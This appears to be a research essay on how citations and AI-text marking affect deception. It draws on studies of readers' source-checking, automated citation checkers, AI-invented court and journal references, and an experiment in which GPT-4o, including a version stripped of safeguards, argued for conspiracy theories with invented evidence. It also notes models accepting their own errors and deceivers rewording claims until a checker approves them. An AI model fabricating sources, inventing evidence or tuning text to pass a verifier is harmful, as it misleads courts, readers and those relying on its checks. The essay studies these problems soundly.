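Developers can also mark AI text. To add a *watermark*, software follows a secret rule to make certain words slightly more likely as the model writes. A detector that uses the same rule can later find the pattern. Copying preserves the pattern, but paraphrasing and translation weaken it by replacing words. *Signed metadata* is a record of a file's origin with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The record is attached to the file, so copying only the text loses it.

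The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide text-generating systems to mark the output so that machines can detect it as AI-generated, as far as is technically feasible. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

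These marks, like the proposed "ChatGPT Record" label in search results, do not include the evidence for a claim. They would matter more if readers treated unsourced AI text differently from other text, because readers would then need to know which text an AI system wrote.

### Distrusting text without sources

If people put little trust in unsourced AI outputs, as Forethought suggests, a deceiver who removed a citation would lose credibility only when readers recognised the text as AI-made. The deceiver can avoid this by presenting the text as their own.

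Detectors of AI-written text are a weak remedy. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 civil complaints filed in four American county courts. On one sample, changing a single detector setting raised the share flagged as AI-written from roughly 10% to roughly 98%. Standard legal phrases contain little that a detector can use, so detectors may do better on other kinds of text. Even so, the researchers warn that estimates for a whole population are more reliable than accusations about a single filing.

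The norm would therefore have to cover all unsourced factual claims, whoever wrote them, and here it meets the problem that people seldom cite sources in everyday writing. Suppose 5% of the posts on a website are deceptive, and none of those gives a source. If 90% of the honest posts also lack one, the chance that an unsourced post is deceptive is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 5.5%.

The missing source has told the reader almost nothing. If only 20% of honest posts lacked a source, the chance would be

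0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%.

Distrusting text without citations makes sense where honest writers normally cite, such as in court briefs, scholarly papers and Wikipedia articles. Friends don't normally cite sources in private messages, so applying the same rule there would mean distrusting them.

Whether removal then becomes costly depends on what else the deceiver could do. Consider a writer with a false claim and a real source that does not support it. Let *t*₁ be the share of readers who believe the claim with the source attached and *t*₀ the share who believe it without. Let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the chances of exposure in each case, *g* the gain if every reader believes the claim, and *L*, as before, the loss from exposure. Removing the source costs more than it saves when

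(*t*₁ − *t*₀) × *g* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*.

Suppose *g* and *L* are both 100, the source raises the chance of exposure from 10% to 30%, and 60% of readers believe the sourced version. Removing the source lowers the writer's expected loss from exposure by 20. If 50% of readers would believe the claim without the source, removal lowers the expected gain from belief by 10, so the writer deletes the link. If only 20% would believe it, removal lowers the expected gain by 40, so the writer keeps the link.

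Keeping the link here means keeping a misleading citation. A strict norm may therefore push deceivers to misuse sources instead of removing them. The *Perconti* citation misused a real case, though apparently through carelessness. The shift to misuse helps the audience only if somebody opens the source. An anonymous account has a low *L*, so even a small gain in trust is a reason for it to attach a source, however irrelevant.

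Another option is to restore sources after someone has removed them. On the social network X, readers can attach a *community note* to a misleading post, and X displays the note if people across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought imagines AI systems writing such notes, with links to evidence, for content anywhere on the internet. In late 2025 it put the cost at roughly one to ten cents for a short post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. This approach works without the writer's cooperation, and without knowing whether an AI system wrote the text. But Forethought expects that most people would not seek out such tools themselves, so platforms or browsers would need to display the notes.

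## Whether readers check citations, and how citations affect trust

Most people who read an AI answer do not open its sources, but citations still make them trust the answer slightly more. One bad link among good ones seems to reduce that trust very little. A writer who plants a false citation still takes a risk, because a single reader who checks the source can publicise the problem.

### How often readers open a source

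*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) recorded how 12 undergraduates used references in nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The students asked each system set questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. The researchers told them to judge whether each answer was accurate but did not mention references.

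The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time in every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 on a 5-point scale, even for systems with less accurate references.

Twelve students are too few to rank nine systems, and a student who already knows why leaves turn red has no need to check a source. But the students were told to judge accuracy, which should have encouraged them to check, so people probably check less in ordinary use.

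Much larger data from the Pew Research Center support this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview, Google's generated summary with links to sources. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked on ordinary results in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

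The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources and collected the overviews in April, by which time some sources may have changed. People also have no reason to check anything in many searches. Even if the true rate were several times higher, checking would still be rare.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and could hover over a citation number to see the web address behind it. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. The paper calls this "checking", but hovering is a weaker check than opening the page, and the paper does not report whether anyone did that.

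Clicking was more common in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment in which 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from an AI system. Each person received four answers with sources and four without. Of the participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked every time they could. Those 45, about 15% of the group, accounted for 57% of the answers that anyone checked.

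| Study | Task | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday Google searches | Clicking on one of the first three cited sources | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Asking a chatbot one's own questions | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging whether answers were accurate | Clicking on a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of nine systems |
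| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Answering hard questions | Clicking on at least one source | 26% of answers |

People seem to check citations more when the task gives them a reason to, although the studies also differ in other ways. Being observed may also lead people to check more. In a companion study to the last one, participants thought aloud as they worked, and the click rate was higher, at 64%.

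### What citations do to trust

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 303 participants received chatbot answers of up to three sentences with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links that a Google search had found for their answer, while others saw random links from other people's questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be due to chance. Trust was significantly lower with random citations than with valid ones.

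Ding and colleagues also say that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weak. They estimate that a citation raises trust by 0.39 points, and that this gain is 0.27 points smaller when the citation is random. That leaves a gain of about 0.13 points, not much larger than the standard error of either estimate (0.09).

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had hovered over. People who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust. When participants had hovered over random, irrelevant citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations (7.55 compared with 7.73). Their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall significantly.

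In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 814 saw the text without links, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable links. The researchers used other groups to test different features. Participants rated each answer on 7-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

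Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. Li and Aral then replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust was 0.02 points lower with the bad link, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trust was also not significantly lower among participants whose first answer contained a bad link, even though they spent the most time on the page during that answer.

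These effects are small. The gain of 0.09 is 1.5% of the scale's range, while the gain from one citation in Ding and colleagues' experiment is about 4%. Li and Aral repeatedly reshuffled the group assignments to see how often chance alone would produce such a gain, and got a p-value of 0.03. The effect is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Colour highlighting that marked statements as supported online or doubtful had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.16 points.

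Citations raised trust a little in both experiments. The results differ on whether bad citations reduce it, probably because the experiments were designed differently. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, every link in a random set was irrelevant, so readers could discover the problem by hovering over any of them. Li and Aral changed only one link per answer, which was easy to miss, so their result is little evidence about answers in which every link is bad.

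*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* varied whether the answer was true, which neither of the experiments above did, and its results are more encouraging. Half of the AI answers were wrong, but the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When answers came without explanations, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with correct ones from 67% to 73%.

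When the AI answer was wrong, participants who clicked on a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click. Careful people may click more, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. Most answers from those who clicked were still wrong, though this failure rate is probably higher than usual because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.

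Some participants also distrusted answers without sources, as Forethought hopes people will. In written comments, 29 said they had rejected an AI answer because it had no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag".

The number of citations can also influence readers. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's choices between pairs of AI answers and found that they preferred answers with more citations. Ding and colleagues found no such advantage for five citations over one, perhaps because their participants never saw the two side by side.

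Chatbots that cite sources more often are not reliably more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was accurate in 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was accurate in 93.7%. The study compared only six models, too few to rule out a relationship between citation frequency and accuracy.

### The odds of catching a false citation

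Suppose a report has 50 citations, five of them false, and a reader opens five at random. The chance that all five are sound is

45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48 × 42/47 × 41/46 ≈ 0.58,

so the reader finds a false one 42% of the time. If the report has only one false citation, the chance is 5/50, or 10%. A deceiver who needs readers to believe only one false claim can therefore hide it among 49 accurate ones.

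More readers improve these odds quickly. If *n* readers each open five citations at random, the chance that at least one finds the single false citation is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Readers who each open five citations | One false citation | Five false citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 42% |
| 3 | 27% | 81% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.6% |
| 30 | 96% | Almost 100% |

A large audience can make up for a low rate of checking. Suppose one of a report's 50 citations is false, and one reader in a hundred opens a single citation at random. With 1,000 readers, ten check a citation, and the chance that at least one of them finds the false one is about 18%. With 10,000 readers, 100 check a citation, and the chance rises to 87%.

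Real readers probably do worse than this, because they do not choose links at random. If most of them open only the first few, thousands of readers may miss a false citation near the end of a long report.

A reader also has to recognise the problem after opening the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to compare AI answers with the articles they came from. Those who had the full article caught roughly three quarters of the wrong answers. At that rate, the lone reader's 10% chance falls to about 7%. A reader who spots a false citation also has to tell others before it can protect them.

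A deceiver has much more to fear from a motivated opponent than from a casual reader. Opponents can start with the claim that matters most or open all 50 sources, and they have a reason to publish what they find, as the opposing lawyers did in *Leiske v. Kidd*.

This is why the prospect of checking can deter a false claim even if most readers never open a source. Suppose exposure would harm the writer five times as much as the claim would help. By the earlier inequality, the claim is then not worth making once the chance of exposure passes 20%. If readers who open the false citation recognise and report it, one reader who opens five of the 50 citations gives a 10% chance of exposure, and three such readers give 27%. Three are therefore enough to deter the claim, however many others read the report.

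A private message lacks this protection. When a fraudster writes to one victim, that victim is probably the only person who might check the citations, and may never click on them.

### Software that opens every source

Automatic checkers could open every source, whether or not a reader is suspicious. The simplest ones only confirm that a reference exists. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a program that compares a reference's title, authors, year and place of publication with scholarly databases, without using a language model. If the program can't determine whether the reference exists, it marks it as unconfirmed.

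Such a program cannot detect a misattributed claim. Checkers that read only abstracts can also miss one, because abstracts often omit the conditions and limits of a result (*SemanticCite*, 2025). The automated research system *ScientistOne* (2026) uses a checker of this kind, which asks a language model whether a paper's abstract supports the claim.

*RefVerifier* (2026) looks for evidence in the full text of cited papers when it can find a free copy. On real manuscripts, its verdicts reached 71% agreement, and a typical run took 11 minutes. That is fast enough for an editor or a careful author, but the agreement is too low to accept the verdicts without reading the passages. *RefVerifier* also states that wider use would require legal access to more full texts.

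Legal claims may be harder still. For *GANDR* (2026), two annotators with legal training sorted 148 claims into supported, partly supported, unsupported and miscited. The tool's verdict exactly matched theirs in only 45.8% of cases. Of the 35 claims that the tool labelled miscited and on which the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 15 as miscited. The sample had equal numbers of each verdict, so these figures do not describe a normal legal document. The tool and the annotators often both marked a claim as lacking proper support but classified the problem differently.

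How a checker presents its evidence also matters. Irons and colleagues gave 162 people AI answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, a second saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

| Evidence provided | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
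| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | About 40% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Measuring only overall accuracy would miss this problem, because the three groups did not differ significantly on it (81–86%). People with AI explanations accepted most of the wrong answers, but they also accepted nearly all the correct ones.

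The experiment was a hard test for AI explanations because the researchers told the model to justify each answer. A model told to look for faults might help more. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake. People judged answers that required a list or a summary most accurately when they had the full article, perhaps because three paragraphs left out some of what they needed.

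Making readers more sceptical may not change what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that set out the evidence for each claim separately. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this display, but they did not rely significantly less on the model's text when writing their own. This may be because they had limited time and had to learn an unfamiliar tool.

### When the checker shares the writer's faults

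An automatic checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. Suppose a model reads that a drug lowered mortality "in patients over 70" and writes that the drug lowered mortality in general. A checker built on a similar model may also overlook the age limit and approve the citation.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. The overlap was larger among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or basic architecture. A second model is therefore a less independent check than it sounds, especially if both models come from one company.

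*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models are too lenient with their own errors. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. After accounting for how lenient each model was and how hard each error was to spot, models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it. Checking a citation is a different task, but there is no obvious reason why it would be free of this bias.

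Stronger models' errors can also be harder to catch. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weaker models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easy to reject. Stronger models do this less, and their wrong answers are more coherent, so checkers accept more of them.

A second checker helps less when it shares the first one's faults. Suppose a report has ten unsupported claims and the first checker misses 20% of them, leaving two. A second checker that also misses 20%, but independently, would leave an average of 0.4. If it misses exactly the same claims as the first, two remain, and the reader has two approvals for each of them.

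Shared faults also weaken the protection of a large audience. If a million readers use the same checker and it always misses a certain false citation, their checks are no more likely to catch it than a single check. A deceiver could run the checker before publishing and reword the claim until it passes.

Using a model from another developer should help somewhat, though models from different companies also share errors. Another option is to show readers the source text instead of a model's verdict. Irons and colleagues used a keyword-matching program to select the three paragraphs in their experiment. The program searched the article for words from the AI answer, so a wrong answer could lead it to the wrong part of the article, but it always returned the article's own text.

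## What happens where citations are mandatory: courts and scholarly publishing

Lawyers and scholars have to cite sources whether or not they use AI, so their experience shows what a citation rule achieves. Invented references have slipped through in both professions since chatbots became common. The duty to cite has still been useful, because anyone can prove the error by looking up the cited case or paper and finding that it doesn't exist.

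### How many invented authorities reach the courts

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

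Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It held 149 cases that June and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The cases come from dozens of countries, but coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Hicks reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) that most cases involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

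New cases may now be falling. Charlotin counted 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth by November 23. He credits better AI models for most of the decline.

The real decline is probably smaller. The four figures add up to 1,390, and the 690 cases known in mid-December 2025 bring that to 2,080, which is 254 short of the total. Some of the missing cases may date from the last two weeks of December, but Charlotin probably found many of them later, and he may still find more from 2026. Courts also take time to rule, so a drop in decisions reflects what people filed weeks or months earlier.

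The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of British cases, which reached 100 entries in October 2026 and 101 by early November, according to the Guardian. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), he recalls that in February 2025 he knew of only two or three British cases and expected better technology to solve the problem by now. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism made a third count by searching published judgments from England and Wales. The Guardian published the results, and Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises them. In one of the cases, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

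| Tracker | Area and period | What it counts | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | Worldwide, since 2023 | Decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, with a few exceptions | 2,334 |
| Lee | United Kingdom | Confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, and related false citations | 101 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | England and Wales, 2026 | Cases with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools | At least 25 |

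The British figures can't be compared directly. Lee counts research entries, which may not match judgments one to one, and includes cases where nobody has established that AI was involved. The Bureau's count covers problems other than citations, such as AI-written witness statements.

Lawyers or law firms were responsible for 18% of Lee's first 100 entries, and people representing themselves for 64%. The rest were mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more mistakes. Employment and First-tier tribunals, where many people appear without a lawyer, accounted for 45% of the entries.

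None of these counts gives a rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". Lee told the Guardian that the known cases could be only the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower-court decisions go unpublished. Both could be right, since the known cases are few compared with all court filings and there could be many unknown ones.

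### The imaginary case in a Crown prosecutor's decision

A High Court judgment of October 29, 2026, records how one invented case came to light. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, was prosecuting a 14-year-old boy for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. His lawyers asked the CPS to reconsider. On April 21, a senior prosecutor decided to continue and gave written reasons that cited a 2024 case called *R v J* three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

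The boy then challenged it in the High Court. The court's *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)* (2026) shows that the challenge was under way by July 15. But the CPS did not send his lawyers the written reasons until October 7, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The lawyers looked for *R v J* and found that it did not exist. By October 15, the prosecutor had signed a witness statement that called the citation an error. She said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009.

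The false citation had therefore gone undetected for 169 days while only the CPS could read it, despite a more senior prosecutor's review. It was discovered about a week after the other side received the document.

After the correction, the boy's lawyers asked to add a complaint that the principles the prosecutor attributed to *R v JTB* were not in that case, contradicted CPS guidance and were wrong in law. They were now alleging a misattributed claim instead of a fabricated citation, much as the opposing lawyers did after the corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*.

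The two judges, Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall, recorded that both sides agreed *R v J* "does not exist". They called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", but when they asked whether this affected the result, they wrote, "Our firm answer is no." Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes their reasoning that the result depended on whether the principles themselves were wrong. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others. They refused to add the complaint and dismissed the challenge.

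This reasoning is sound but limited. A fabricated citation proves that the writer did not check the source, but the legal principle it is cited for may still be correct. The boy's lawyers could prove that the case did not exist by looking it up, but they still had to argue about the law.

The judgment doesn't mention AI or explain where *R v J* came from. The Guardian reported on November 3 that it understood the case had appeared in an AI summary during an internet search. The CPS confirmed only that the error arose from online legal research. It carried out an internal review and reminded staff to take case law from trusted legal sources. As Rose points out, the judges did not indicate they would take any action over the citation.

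A similar incident had already occurred at the CPS. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reported in July that CPS lawyers had cited two fake cases in written submissions to the High Court. According to Rose, those errors were discovered before the hearing and did not affect the judgment.

### Penalties in court

Courts can punish false citations severely but often do not. In June 2025, Dame Victoria Sharp, then one of the most senior judges in England, warned lawyers that misusing AI could lead to anything from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

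American outcomes from April 2026 vary just as widely. Charlotin lists a warning for a lawyer who misrepresented four cases and a reprimand for a self-represented litigant who cited one invented case. In *United States v. Farris*, an appeals court disqualified a lawyer, denied payment for the work already done and referred the matter to the bar for possible discipline. The lawyer had used Westlaw CoCounsel, an AI tool made for legal work.

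How lawyers respond to being caught can matter as much as the original error. Judge Castel punished the *Mata* lawyers partly because they defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record. Masnick, of the website Techdirt, reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had tried to correct a brief containing fake cases by replacing it with one that contained more of them.

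It is hard to tell whether the penalties work. Known cases multiplied for years after the *Mata* fine, but the use of AI in legal work also grew, so the fine may still have prevented some errors. The decline in 2026 could come from better models, fear of punishment, or easier checking. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help test this, because fear of professional discipline should affect only the lawyers, while better models should help both groups.

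Some courts now state the duty to check citations more explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new American court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

Only the first half of that duty is easy to automate. Hicks describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, that checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million and flags any it cannot find. To find out whether a later court has overturned a real case, a lawyer needs a *citator*, a database that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions, and somebody has to read the case to check that it supports the argument.

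As models improve, their errors may shift towards these harder cases. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments. *Texas Lawyer* likewise suggested in November 2026 that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations.

### Invented references in scientific papers

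Scholarly papers are easier to study than court filings because many more are public and they list their references in a consistent format. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, which publish manuscripts before or without peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

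The researchers searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. They used GPT-4o mini to set aside references that probably pointed to websites or other non-academic sources. They then extracted the remaining titles again, repeated the search, and searched Google Scholar for those still not found.

A title that is still missing may be real, because databases have gaps and software sometimes misreads a reference. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of missing titles before chatbots became common and counted only the increase since then as inventions. If 1% of titles were missing before 2023 and 1.4% are missing now, a million references would include 14,000 missing titles, and the estimate would be 4,000 inventions.

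| Collection | References checked | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

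Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year. This number is less precise than it looks, because almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined only one paper in ten and apparently scaled up the result.

The method also assumes that nothing else increased the share of missing titles after 2022. If authors began citing obscure or very recent works more often, for example, some of the increase would not be due to invented references. But there is good evidence that AI is the main cause. The share of missing titles had been steady until late 2022, and the estimated share of invented references was higher in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing. Across fields on arXiv, the correlation was 0.44.

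Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, and one of their rules supports this. They accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, even without a record of the work itself. An invented title could pass this test once enough authors had copied it. The researchers found a growing number of titles in Google Scholar that matched no real publication but appeared in other papers' references. This circular citation could gradually make fakes harder to detect.

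The estimate gives a total but doesn't identify which papers contain invented references. In the example above, the calculation doesn't show which 4,000 of the 14,000 missing titles were invented. Accusing an author requires checking individual references, which other researchers have done on a smaller scale. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (*HalluCitation Matters*, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at computational linguistics conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

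### Why the false references get through

Moderators at arXiv screen papers before posting them, with help from software. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected most of the rejected manuscripts for other faults.

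Peer review did not catch many more false references. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with references that a search could not find through to journal publication. Authors, reviewers and editors had left 85.3% of those references in place. Some may be ordinary errors rather than inventions, since the method cannot distinguish the two in individual cases.

The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had noticeably fewer invented references, and the least influential tenth had more. Among the journals in between, influence made no consistent difference.

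Reviewers miss fake references partly because the fakes are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references were missing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were missing rose by only 0.1 points. A reviewer who checks only a few references will usually find nothing wrong.

The invented references can also look convincing. The real researchers they named had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable genuine references. A reviewer who recognises a famous name may see no reason to search for the title.

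Inexperience probably contributes too. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers, and small teams had more invented references than large ones. People new to a field are less likely to notice that a cited paper does not exist.

Scholars can face serious penalties when AI-generated references are found in their work. In December 2025, Hong Kong Free Press reported that a University of Hong Kong professor had stepped down as associate dean after a scandal over AI-generated references. But Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, so they cannot show whether any penalties introduced since then have reduced the problem.

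### Who checks, how soon and at what cost to the author

Courts and scholarly publishing both require citations, but they differ in how strongly they enforce accuracy:

| | Court filings | Internal CPS record | Preprints | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Opposing lawyers and the judge | A senior colleague, then opposing lawyers after disclosure | Moderators, then any reader | Reviewers and editors, then any reader |
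| How soon | Often before the ruling | After more than five months | Before posting, but without a systematic check of references | Before publication, but many false references remain |
| Is the author named? | Usually, at least to the court | Yes, in the judgment | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty | From a warning to a fine, disqualification or professional discipline | Internal review, with no action indicated by the court | Rejection or damage to reputation | Rejection or damage to reputation |

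The biggest difference is who checks the citations. Authors are named in every column, so that cannot explain why a false citation is more dangerous in court. Opposing lawyers are paid to find faults and can use them immediately, while reviewers and moderators usually gain nothing from searching for each title. The CPS record supports this explanation especially well, because the same document passed an internal review and then failed within days of reaching an opponent.

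That advantage disappears in cases without an effective opponent. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge may be the only person able to recognise a false authority. The trackers cannot show how many fake cases opponents missed, because they list only the ones somebody caught.

The earlier inequality, *g* > *p* × *L*, describes someone who knows a claim is false. A careless author makes a different choice, which is whether to spend time checking. Let *c* be the cost of checking and *q* the chance that the references contain a fake. Checking pays when

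*c* < *q* × *p* × *L*.

Suppose checking a brief's citations takes $100 of a lawyer's time, an opponent would catch a fake citation 80% of the time, and being caught costs $5,000. If 5% of such briefs contain a fake, skipping the check has an expected cost of $200, so checking is worth the money. If better models reduce that share to 1%, the expected cost falls to $40, and a lawyer who thinks only about money stops checking. A scholar whose reviewers catch 2% of fakes has even less reason to check, because with a 5% chance of a fake and the same loss from being caught, the expected cost of skipping the check is only $5.

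These numbers are invented, but they suggest that making references easier to check may do more than increasing fines. Software that looks up every reference in a brief or manuscript could reduce *c* to almost zero, and courts and journals could run it on everything they receive. This would remove most fabricated citations but few misattributed claims, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect.

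### Carelessness and intent

Most of the known offenders seem to have been careless. The scientific papers typically mix a few invented references with many real ones, as expected when authors accept a chatbot's suggestions without checking them. Lee warns that an entry in his tracker does not prove dishonesty. The *Mata* lawyers also began by relying on ChatGPT for research, though Judge Castel found that they acted in bad faith after others questioned the cases.

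These examples are therefore weak evidence about people who set out to deceive. A lawyer planning to mislead a court is unlikely to cite a nonexistent case, because the other side can quickly disprove it. Quoting a real case selectively or exaggerating what it decided would be safer. Opposing lawyers might object, but the dispute would look like an ordinary disagreement about the law, and a tracker of AI errors might never record it.

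A deceiver can also choose a kind of document that needs no citations, which leaves a citation checker with nothing to check. The Guardian described an assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked it for a victim's statement. The officer wanted the "most tear-jerking" version possible, to secure the longest sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, and the police removed the officer from frontline duty.

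## Whether a rule of accuracy stops a tool from misleading an audience

A careful deceiver can mislead people with a one-sided selection of true statements. Telling an AI model to use only accurate claims therefore makes it less effective at deceiving people, but not harmless. In the main experiment on this question, the instruction made the model about 60% less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. A citation rule might achieve less, because a model can attach a real source to every true statement in a misleading argument.

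### Arguing for and against the same theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. Participants then chatted with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again.

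The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third also used standard GPT-4o, but its instructions no longer allowed invented evidence and included a *truth constraint*, an instruction to argue only with accurate claims.

| Model and instruction | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Fall divided by rise | False claims when arguing for it |
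|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, may invent evidence | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 0.9 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, may invent evidence | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 1.1 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 2.4 | 5.9% |

The fourth column is a rough measure of the asymmetric persuasion that Finnveden wants. The standard model spread beliefs about as well as it corrected them when it could invent evidence. Under the truth constraint, it was more than twice as good at correcting beliefs as at spreading them. An automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true.

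Even without the constraint, the truth had one advantage that doesn't appear in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

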